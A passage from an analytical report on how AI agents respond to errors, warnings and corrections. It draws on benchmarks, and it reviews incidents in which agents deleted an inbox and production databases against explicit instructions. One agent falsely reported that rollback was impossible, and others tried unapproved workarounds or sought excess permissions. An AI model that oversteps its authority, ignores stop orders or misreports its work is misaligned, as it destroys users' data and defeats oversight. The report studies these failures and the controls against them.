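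The large model could fix most of the problems without being told what they were, so a high rate of improvement after feedback is partly evidence of ability. The feedback itself added 19 points for the large model and 27 for the small one. The large model still left 11% of the problems unresolved after a user had pointed them out. That resembles the earlier result, though a user's complaint may be vaguer than the feedback in the 2025 experiment.

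### When a tool fails and the agent needs another route

Agents get much of their feedback from tools. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can find another way to finish a task when a tool stops working. They turned a collection of database questions into 830 test problems and 4,450 functions, and the agent could find these functions with a search tool. Each problem had at least two solutions that shared no functions. Often one solution used a single function and the other combined two or more.

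In the difficult condition, the benchmark disabled the first function the agent tried to use to solve the problem. The agent received a plainly worded error message that the function was unavailable, with an instruction to try a different one. An agent that used this feedback perfectly would have scored the same in both conditions.

| Model | Correct with all functions working | Correct after a function was disabled | Share of accuracy lost |
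|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |

Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy when the researchers gave it only the three functions it needed. When it had 81 functions to choose from, its accuracy after a failure dropped below 40%. So it could usually carry out the backup plan but had trouble finding it. In 53% to 66% of each model's failures on the full test, its searches never found the right function.

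Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether "election" meant a national or a regional one. Even with hints to remove the ambiguity, two models still lost about a third of their accuracy after a failure. Larger models in the same family answered more questions correctly but were no better at withstanding the loss of a function.

Wang and colleagues also gave agents problems that had become impossible because no available function suited the task. Llama 3.3 often gave up, which was the right response, while Qwen 2.5 usually continued until it ran out of turns. Persistence alone is therefore not a sign of responsiveness, since an agent that keeps looking for a backup plan does well on the main test but badly on this one.

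#### What newer agents do after an error

The models in that study are old, and the researchers left out the newest commercial ones because of the cost. Later tests suggest that strong agents handle visible faults better. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) recovered from every tool failure in a chain of calculations. Sonnet 4.6 did so by working out the answer by hand. Most agents in the Princeton study also lost little accuracy from injected tool faults, though these faults were mild.

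*LH-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a longer task, turning visual designs into working websites. Across 96 runs, the agents encountered 590 errors and corrected 70% of them. Codex with GPT-5.2 corrected 74%, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 corrected 71%, and Gemini's command-line agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 64%. The agents recovered from over 85% of errors with precise messages, like those a compiler produces, but from 17% of errors with ambiguous signals about configuration. Clear messages probably help, though syntax errors may also be easier to fix than configuration problems. A language model identified the errors and recoveries, so the percentages depend on its accuracy.

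Both tests show that current agents can often repair or work around a fault. Neither makes an agent search thousands of functions for a substitute, so they don't show that current agents would keep their accuracy in the 2025 test.

#### Faults that produce no error message

A tool can also return a plausible but wrong value. In the refund case, a booking system might return the record of another passenger with the same surname. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares how agents respond to wrong values and to reported errors, in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

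Subtracting the false alarm rate, as in the illustrative measure, shows that agents responded to reported errors 64.5 percentage points more often than to sound results, but to silent errors only 32 points more often. Asking agents to check the result of every call did not close the gap between reported and silent errors. Versions of the models that reason at length changed their plans more often than the ordinary versions, but they noticed fewer faults and did not recover more often.

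Noticing a fault is also different from recovering from it. Two fault-free runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time, so a tester cannot expect a higher figure after a fault. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. This fits the results for disabled functions in *Hell or High Water*.

In *OrchestraBench*, the Claude models that recovered from every tool failure never recovered when the researchers contaminated the agent's information or caused it to act too early. Retrying didn't help because the cause remained. The test had only 30 runs per model for each kind of failure, all on simple arithmetic, and the recovery rates changed when the researchers used a loan application instead. Still, the result is recent and comes from strong models, and it suggests that they are better at responding to an error message than at detecting faulty information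 that looks normal.

### When the record of a failure encourages a repeat

After a failed tool call, the scaffold normally adds both the call and the error message to the model's next input. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this made small models more likely to repeat the call.

The experiment used six models from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM2 families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most commercial agents use far larger models. One set of tasks involved the tools of a simulated office, such as a calendar and a contact list. In the other, three of the models repaired short Python programs.

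For each task, Gumaan prepared one wrong action and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that action, before and after the scaffold had recorded its failure. The corrective gain is

G = log P(action | text before the attempt) − log P(action | text with the failed attempt and its error)

G is positive if the record makes a repeat less likely, as intended. It was negative for every model in both sets of tasks. In the office tasks it averaged −17.4, or about −1 for each token of the call, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely. When Gumaan compared only four possible calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

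If they had always chosen the most probable token, the six models would have repeated the failed call word for word on an average of 19% of the office tasks, compared with none before the failure. The three models in the SmolLM2 family would have repeated it on 27% to 43% of tasks, and the other three on 3% or none.

#### Copying the call or misreading the error

The record of a failed call contains the text of the call and an error message. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. Any increase in the probability of repeating the call must then come from having the call in the record. The effect of reading the error message is the further change in that probability when the real message is restored.

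For the largest SmolLM2 model, the call's presence raised the log-probability of a repeat by 11.7, and the error message raised it by another 2.2. Averaged over the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, so they had some ability to read error messages, but copying had a far stronger effect.

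This explains why neither shortening the error message to a category name nor adding a hint about the correct argument changed the probability of repeating the failed call by more than the margin of error. A repeat was more likely when the message quoted the failed call, and also after the same call had failed a second time.

Copying also raised the probability of the correct call, which usually differed from the failed one by only a word or a value. But it raised the failed call's probability much more, so the correct call became less likely relative to the failed one.

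#### Four possible remedies

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each.

| What the scaffold did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
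| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failure was worst because it restored the exact text that had led to the mistake, and a model that always picks the most probable token will repeat the mistake when given the same text. At a higher temperature, the model might have tried something else.

Blocking the exact call nearly ended the repetition but did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the blocked model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message to the end. Jiang and colleagues' solvers also fell short when they could not reuse their old answers.

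The instruction not to repeat failed calls helped the model solve four more tasks, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gumaan does not know why it raised the success rate. With 24 tasks and one small model, the differences in success are tentative. Later in the paper, Gumaan claims that replacing the call raised success and that the instruction increased repetition, which contradicts the paper's results.

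The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, because larger models copied less. A line through the six results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects the extrapolation. The recoveries by Claude models suggest that strong agents don't usually get stuck on a failed call. But leading models showed a related weakness in the goal-drift experiments described earlier, where they often continued the mistakes in another agent's history. The result applies more directly to the small models that companies use to save money.

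### Accurate warnings that lower success

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that warning an agent can do more harm than good, even when a second model can tell that the agent is about to fail.

A small language model, trained as a critic, read each step of a run and estimated the chance that the run would fail. When shown one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic gave the failed run the higher risk about 94% of the time. Whenever the estimated risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

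The researchers tested three agent models on 30 GAIA questions, 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld and 100 HotPotQA questions, which require several facts from different sources. The table gives the success rate without the critic, then the range over four versions of the intervention.

| Model | HotPotQA | GAIA | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57%, then 50–55% | 19%, then 9–15% | 6%, then 7–9% |
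| GLM-4.7 | 70%, then 67–70% | 34%, then 23–31% | 15%, then 13–16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64%, then 35–39% | 47%, then 12–17% | 16%, then 15–17% |

No version improved any model's score on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA. Qwen-3-8B had the largest gain on the household tasks, 2.8 points, which was statistically significant but close to the smallest effect the study could detect.

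#### Why the warnings did harm

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues write the overall effect as

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the failure rate without interventions, r is the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue and d is the share of successful runs that they spoil. Interventions help only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula gives a gain of between four and five points. An agent that failed half the time with the same r and d would lose 22 points.

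Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would have answered correctly right away. After a single objection, the agent often abandoned a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and triggered more warnings.

Timing the interventions with the critic was hardly better than timing them at random. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% with no interventions, 51% with the critic and 49% when the same number of interventions came at random moments. More detailed feedback did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model explained what might be wrong, Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 50% to 54%, still below its score with no interventions. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 37% to 25%.

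A perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just four to eight points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result, which is equivalent to pass@2, would have added seven to eleven points, but this requires a judge that can recognise the better result.

#### What the two rates can and cannot show

The rates r and d record what happens after justified and unjustified warnings respectively, but they don't exactly match the two halves of the illustrative measure, because part of d is ordinary inconsistency. An agent that succeeded at random on 11% of attempts would fail its second attempt at a task it had just solved 89% of the time, even without a warning. A d of 56% therefore doesn't show that warnings turned more than half of the successes into failures. To measure the effect of the warnings, a tester would also have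 to compare two unwarned runs, as *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* does with its fault-free runs.

This problem does not affect the overall success rates, so the large losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are still valid, but it does make the proposed threshold less useful than it looks. In any trial, p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when the interventions rescue more runs than they spoil, and so raise the success rate. A company could therefore skip the formula and compare the success rates with and without warnings. A trial of 50 tasks would probably reveal a loss of 26 points, but not a loss of two or three.

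#### Advice to newer agents

The three agent models are not among the strongest of 2026, and most of the critic's warnings gave no reason. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested more specific advice on agents working in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Each agent had to read some files, create an issue, write a report and check the result. The instructions supplied the exact wording, so the test measured whether agents carried out the steps rather than how well they wrote. An agent that tried to finish too early received either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral invitation to take one more turn.

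GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice. It did worse with the advice in 20 matched pairs of runs and better in two. In all 20, the simulated GitLab fault came with a request to wait one or five seconds. The agent still had all its tools, but it used none of them and reported the task incomplete. The advice ended with an instruction to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked, and the agent apparently treated a short wait as a block. Gupta cannot tell whether that instruction or another part of the message caused these failures.

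GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, had a similar problem. In an earlier experiment, advice lowered its success by 7.9 points, with 17 losses, all during bursts of server errors, and no gains in 215 pairs. After Gupta revised the recovery policy and gave the agent more information about what had happened, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs instead of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude neither gained nor lost, because they already completed every recoverable case without the advice.

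Badly worded advice can therefore harm even strong agents' performance, and good advice may help them little on tasks they can already do. For example, if an airline's refund agent already handles 95% of requests correctly, adding a warning system can prevent mistakes in only the remaining 5%, and it could disrupt the many decisions the agent already gets right.

### Giving way to wrong corrections

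These experiments provide some evidence that agents abandon correct work when challenged, but they do not measure sycophancy itself. The challenges were warnings from a critic in the agent's own scaffold, and an agent might resist a user's opinion more or less firmly than it resists those warnings. The false alarms in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* are a different case, because the agents found fault with sound results without being prompted.

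The direct test is to have someone the agent is meant to help make a false claim. In the refund case, the simulated customer would insist that gold members may cancel any ticket, first politely, then with an invented policy quotation, and then with a threat to complain. The tester would check the database after each attempt. An agent that agrees but leaves the booking unchanged has misinformed the customer, and one that cancels the ticket has also cost the airline money. The test would also include a customer who objects just as firmly but is right.

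Training an agent to resist pressure could easily make it stubborn, since an agent that ignores every customer gets a perfect score on the half of the test where the customer's claim is false. The results on confidence suggest that an agent also can't use its own certainty to decide when to hold firm, because a confident model in *Feedback Friction* resisted corrections that were right. It would do better to look up the disputed rule or record again, which works whether the customer is right or wrong.

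### Keeping a correction in later sessions

A correction normally lasts only until the session ends. It can be lost sooner if the scaffold summarises the conversation and leaves the correction out, which one user blamed when an agent kept deleting email. A scaffold can keep a correction across sessions without retraining the model by saving it in a memory file, which it adds to the model's input at the start of each new session.

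For this to work, the agent has to write the correction down accurately, the scaffold has to load the note when it is relevant, and the agent has to apply it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the correction is applied in only about 73% of later cases. The agent must also recognise which cases the correction doesn't cover. After learning that insurance covers illness, it should still refuse an insured economy customer who has just changed her mind.

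The experiments with nearly perfect feedback, disabled functions, failed calls and warnings all end when the task ends, so they don't measure how often an agent that corrects a mistake in one task avoids it in later tasks. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave memory that lasts between tasks to later research.

A tester could measure this by correcting the agent in one session and giving it a new case of the same kind in a fresh one. Identical agents that never received the correction would face the same new case as a control. If 80% of the corrected agents and 30% of the others handle it properly, the correction accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. The test should also include cases that look similar but that the correction doesn't cover, to reveal agents that apply it too widely. Repeating the test after ten or a hundred unrelated sessions would show whether the note still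 has an effect once the file has filled up with other notes.

Memory also makes sycophancy more harmful. If the refund agent gives in to the customer with the gold card, the airline loses the price of one ticket. If the agent also saves "gold members may cancel any ticket" as a rule, it may repeat the mistake for every later gold member. The airline should therefore let only its staff add standing corrections, and keep customers' claims in the notes on their own cases.

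How the agent words a note may matter too. If the copying effect that Gumaan found extends to memory files, a note that quotes the faulty call would show the model the mistake again at the start of every session. This is untested, but stating the correct rule without quoting the faulty call takes no extra work. Each note should also include the date and the name of the person who made the correction, so that staff can find and delete it when the airline changes its insurance rule.

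## What incidents, usage data and surveys show about agents in use

A researcher who tests an agent knows the right answer and can repeat the task. When an agent fails at real work, there is usually only one run, and outsiders learn about it from the person who lost something, the company that sold the agent, or the agent's own explanation. Three well-known incidents, all involving deleted data, show how much can be learned from each of these sources.

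### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own Mac mini, to sort her email. She told it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected it to her larger, real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she killed every running process.

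The best evidence is Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes. They show the agent's commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" for deleting everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. They also show Yue asking what was going on. The size of the loss is less certain. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, gives the number as "hundreds", but an AI system wrote the summary, so it is not independent confirmation.

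Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletions to the scaffold losing her instruction when it compressed a long session. This is plausible, and it would explain why weeks of testing on a small inbox didn't reveal the problem. To confirm it, an investigator would need the text the model received before and after the compression.

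Lost instructions also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, since those messages were new. The model may have received them and continued, or the scaffold may have held them back until the current job was finished. The deletions would look the same in both cases. A developer would have to retrain the model to fix the first problem but could fix the second with ordinary code. A stop button that cuts off the agent's tools would work in either case.

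Yue later told the agent that it had deleted her emails without approval. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it replied "I violated it. You're right to be upset", and promised it wouldn't happen again. She had already accused it, so its agreement adds little evidence. The promise could affect later sessions only if the scaffold saved it.

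The clearest failure was in responsiveness, because the user had the right to halt the agent but could not. The agent also exceeded its authority, which was only to make suggestions. The incident is weaker evidence about consistency, because sorting a large inbox is a different task from sorting a small one. Yue took some of the responsibility herself by calling the episode a "rookie mistake".

### PocketOS's database

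In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. One call removed the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

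The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. The agent had found or been given a token, a kind of password for software, whose permissions covered production as well as staging. Railway's interface erased volumes without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were erased too. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made recovery much easier. An employee with the same token could have done the same damage with one mistaken command.

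The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the data has since been restored, citing both Crane and his infrastructure provider, so the account of the loss and recovery comes from more than one party. Press reports are less reliable on details. Cyber Security News dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday, and Crane wrote that day that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

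The confession in the title of Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a statement in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. As explained earlier, such a statement is weak evidence of why an agent acted, but it may help rule out a lost instruction as the cause. If the listed rules match standing instructions that the scaffold sent at every step, they were probably in the agent's context when it made the call.

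The agent exceeded its authority and responded badly to feedback. The failed credential was a reason to stop and ask, but the agent looked for another route. Testers want agents to do this when a tool breaks, but this agent took a route that nobody had authorised. An engineer would have to rebuild the situation with dummy data and run it many times to find out whether the fault was consistent or rare.

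### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment in building software with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database after he had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The deletion is the best-supported fact in any of the three incidents, because Replit had a strong commercial reason to dispute it.

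The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the agent was wrong by both accounts. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, and the false report would then have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

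The agent's other statements are weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that it rated the disaster 95 out of 100 and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". People often explain their mistakes this way, so a language model can produce that sentence even if nothing like panic caused the deletion. Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports, according to NDTV. This is his own account, and Masad's confirmation of the deletion does not settle whether it is true.

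The agent broke a standing instruction and misreported the state of the data. The people involved did better on accountability. After Lemkin complained publicly, Masad offered a refund, promised an investigation and announced changes. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. In Bovens's terms, this accountability is still incomplete, because Lemkin had no power to make Replit answer.

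| | Yue's inbox | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-supported facts | The agent's commands, in screenshots | Loss and later recovery of the data | Deletion of production data, confirmed by Replit |
| Mainly the owner's account | Orders to stop had no effect | How the agent came to make the call | Invented data and false reports |
| The agent's own statement | It had broken her rule | A list of broken rules | It panicked; rollback was impossible (false) |
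| Missing control | A stop that worked from her phone | A limited token, confirmation, separate backups | Separation of development from production |

All three agents were able to delete the data, and the only safeguard was written instructions not to. Each owner would have been safer with a technical limit, regardless of what was wrong with the model.

### From incidents to a failure rate

Three incidents in nine months don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Depending on how many runs there were, three such deletions could be alarming or remarkably few.

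The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Yue's job made her story attractive to journalists, and Crane and Lemkin both chose to post about theirs. Other companies may not disclose their incidents. In May 2026 the polling firm Censuswide asked 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large American organisations how their employers would react to a serious incident with an agent. More than a third said the organisation would try to resolve it quietly, as Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports. Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents, paid for the survey.

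Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats a story from a vice president at Teramind, a company that sells employee-monitoring software. In the story, an employee at an unnamed large American retailer automated its customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Outsiders can't check the story, and Teramind benefits from the worry it causes. If it is true, the system's consistency made the damage worse, because it repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

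Developers see far more agent runs than any customer, and some disclose failures. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that had acted against its instructions. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company loses money by holding back a product, so the decision is credible evidence of a problem. But outsiders can't tell from it how often the model exceeded its scope, or whether released rival models would have passed the same tests.

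Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) discloses three near misses inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In a third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude sought full administrative control. An automatic check blocked all three. Anthropic published these cases to promote the check, and had no such reason to list actions the check missed. The failed upload resembles the PocketOS case, since both agents responded to an obstacle by trying a workaround nobody had approved.

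### How people supervise a coding agent

Usage records include the uneventful runs that incident reports leave out. The largest published set, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers late 2025 and early 2026. It includes sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about a million individual tool calls by other companies' agents built on Claude.

When this data was collected, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

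Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Not every interruption means the agent made an error. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already received enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they stepped in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The data do not show whether the correction was right or whether the agent followed it, so they measure people's behaviour rather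 than the agent's responsiveness.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval to act. This could mean that the agent has some ability to recognize when it is likely to go wrong, though Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

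Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic compares these figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of nearly five hours, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long a person would need for the task. Users also have good reason to keep tasks short if an agent fails half of its longest ones, so the gap may reflect sensible caution.

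In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and tended to label them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

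### Whether approval catches mistakes

Anthropic's later post on Claude Code reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This figure alone is ambiguous, because approving nearly all of the requests was correct if nearly all of them were safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they did object when looking at the work as a whole.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. Planted errors like this can measure a reviewer's performance. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that repeated approval becomes a habit.

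The testers were working in an artificial environment, and some may have cared less about the files than they would about their own. But that doesn't explain the decline within sessions as easily. The decline supports the warning from Shavit and colleagues that people who must approve many decisions can't examine each one. An approval step might not have saved PocketOS's data if the request had come after dozens of others that afternoon.

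Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company was making the case for its own product, and it gives no matching rate for safe commands blocked by mistake. Without that rate, readers can't tell good judgement from indiscriminate refusal, the same problem as with the agent that always yields to feedback. Among sessions its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those checked automatically. Because the sessions were already flagged, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, and because users chose their own mode, the gap may partly reflect different users or tasks.

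On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Earlier usage data is therefore hard to compare with later data, because a session without manual approval used to reflect a user's choice and may now only mean that the user kept the default settings.

### How companies limit their agents

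Companies tend to let agents take only a small number of steps before a person intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems that were in use or being piloted. Of the 60 systems whose builders reported step counts, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five.

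In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the builders had also laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and the agent had freedom only within each task. One company's agent for investigating faults in its computer systems could read data and write reports but could not change anything. Other teams made agents work in an isolated copy of the system, with fixed checks before any change reached the real one, or gave the agent only the permissions of the employee using it. Controls of these kinds were missing when the Replit and PocketOS databases were deleted.

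Short runs make sense because errors accumulate over a long task. But the limits reflect the builders' caution, and we can't infer from them how the same agents would behave over 50 steps. The limits also make deployed agents look more reliable than the underlying models, because they remove many opportunities to fail.

Builders relied heavily on people to evaluate their agents. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74% had people check the agent's output, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams used no set of test tasks with known answers. Because of the changes between versions described earlier, some teams kept old models running after a newer one broke their agent. When builders ranked their priorities, 38% put technical performance first, which includes reliability. Only 17% put compliance first and 3% governance, so few saw accountability as their most pressing problem.

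Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They present the results as evidence of how builders think, not as fixed rates for the industry. The figures are about a year old, and builders may allow newer models more steps.

### What users worry about

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. People could raise more than one concern, and raised 2.3 on average.

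The interviewer first asked what people hoped for, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". The second question was about AI in general, not agents. Claude sorted the answers into categories. The unreliability category covers invented facts, false citations and the work of checking everything, and doesn't distinguish an erratic system from one that always makes the same mistake.

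One respondent, an employee in Brazil, described taking photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong. About 11% of respondents had the opposite worry, that AI agrees too readily, and one American said Claude had reinforced a false view of family problems. Another 15% were concerned about governance, including the lack of clear liability when AI causes harm.

The ranking depends on who is asked and how. When Anthropic gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked which worried them, 64% chose job loss, more than any other. Regular Claude users have experienced its mistakes, and a list reminds people of dangers they might not have mentioned unprompted. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and neither measures how often AI fails.

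### Who managers think should answer

The Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders, including managers, executives and founders, on who is responsible when AI makes a consequential error. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter named the employee using the AI, a quarter named that employee's manager and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Press reports paraphrase the question differently, with some referring to an agent and others to a chatbot. The difference matters because a leader might blame an employee for trusting a chatbot's answer but not for an action that an agent took alone.

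Workato's survey found more agreement among IT executives. Three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who would blame the vendor. Yet six in ten said IT had never formally approved most of the agents their organisation used, so many expect to answer for agents they didn't approve. The result also suits Workato, which sells a product meant to give companies control over their agents.

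Other vendor surveys report high incident rates using broad definitions. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) describes a survey by G2, an online software marketplace, in which 82% of 1,035 decision-makers said they had experienced an incident with agents. G2 counted hallucinations as incidents, so the figure could include wrong answers that someone noticed at once as well as data leaks. IBM, which sells AI systems and services for managing them, surveyed over 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, 80% said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations planned to change their rules in response. If those answers are accurate, many boards hear about failures without requiring a policy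 change, though the organisations may have corrected the particular fault.

These surveys show whether anyone had settled who was responsible before an incident, but not who would have to pay or explain after one. A court could hold a company liable even if all of its managers blamed the vendor. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* quotes Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the Wharton study, as saying that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it. In the Wharton study, 17% of managers let AI act on its own, with monitoring or spot checks, while 48% required a person's approval first and 35% used it only for suggestions or drafts.

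## How to test the three properties over time and decide whether an agent is fit for use

An agent that learns from a correction should behave differently afterwards, but a simple repeat test scores that change as inconsistency. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses refunds to insured customers who fall ill. A tester gives it such a case five times on Monday, and it refuses every time. On Tuesday a supervisor corrects it, and on Wednesday it approves the refund in all five runs. Its success rate over the ten runs is one half, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, the lowest possible score, although it would have scored 1, the highest, if it had ignored the correction.

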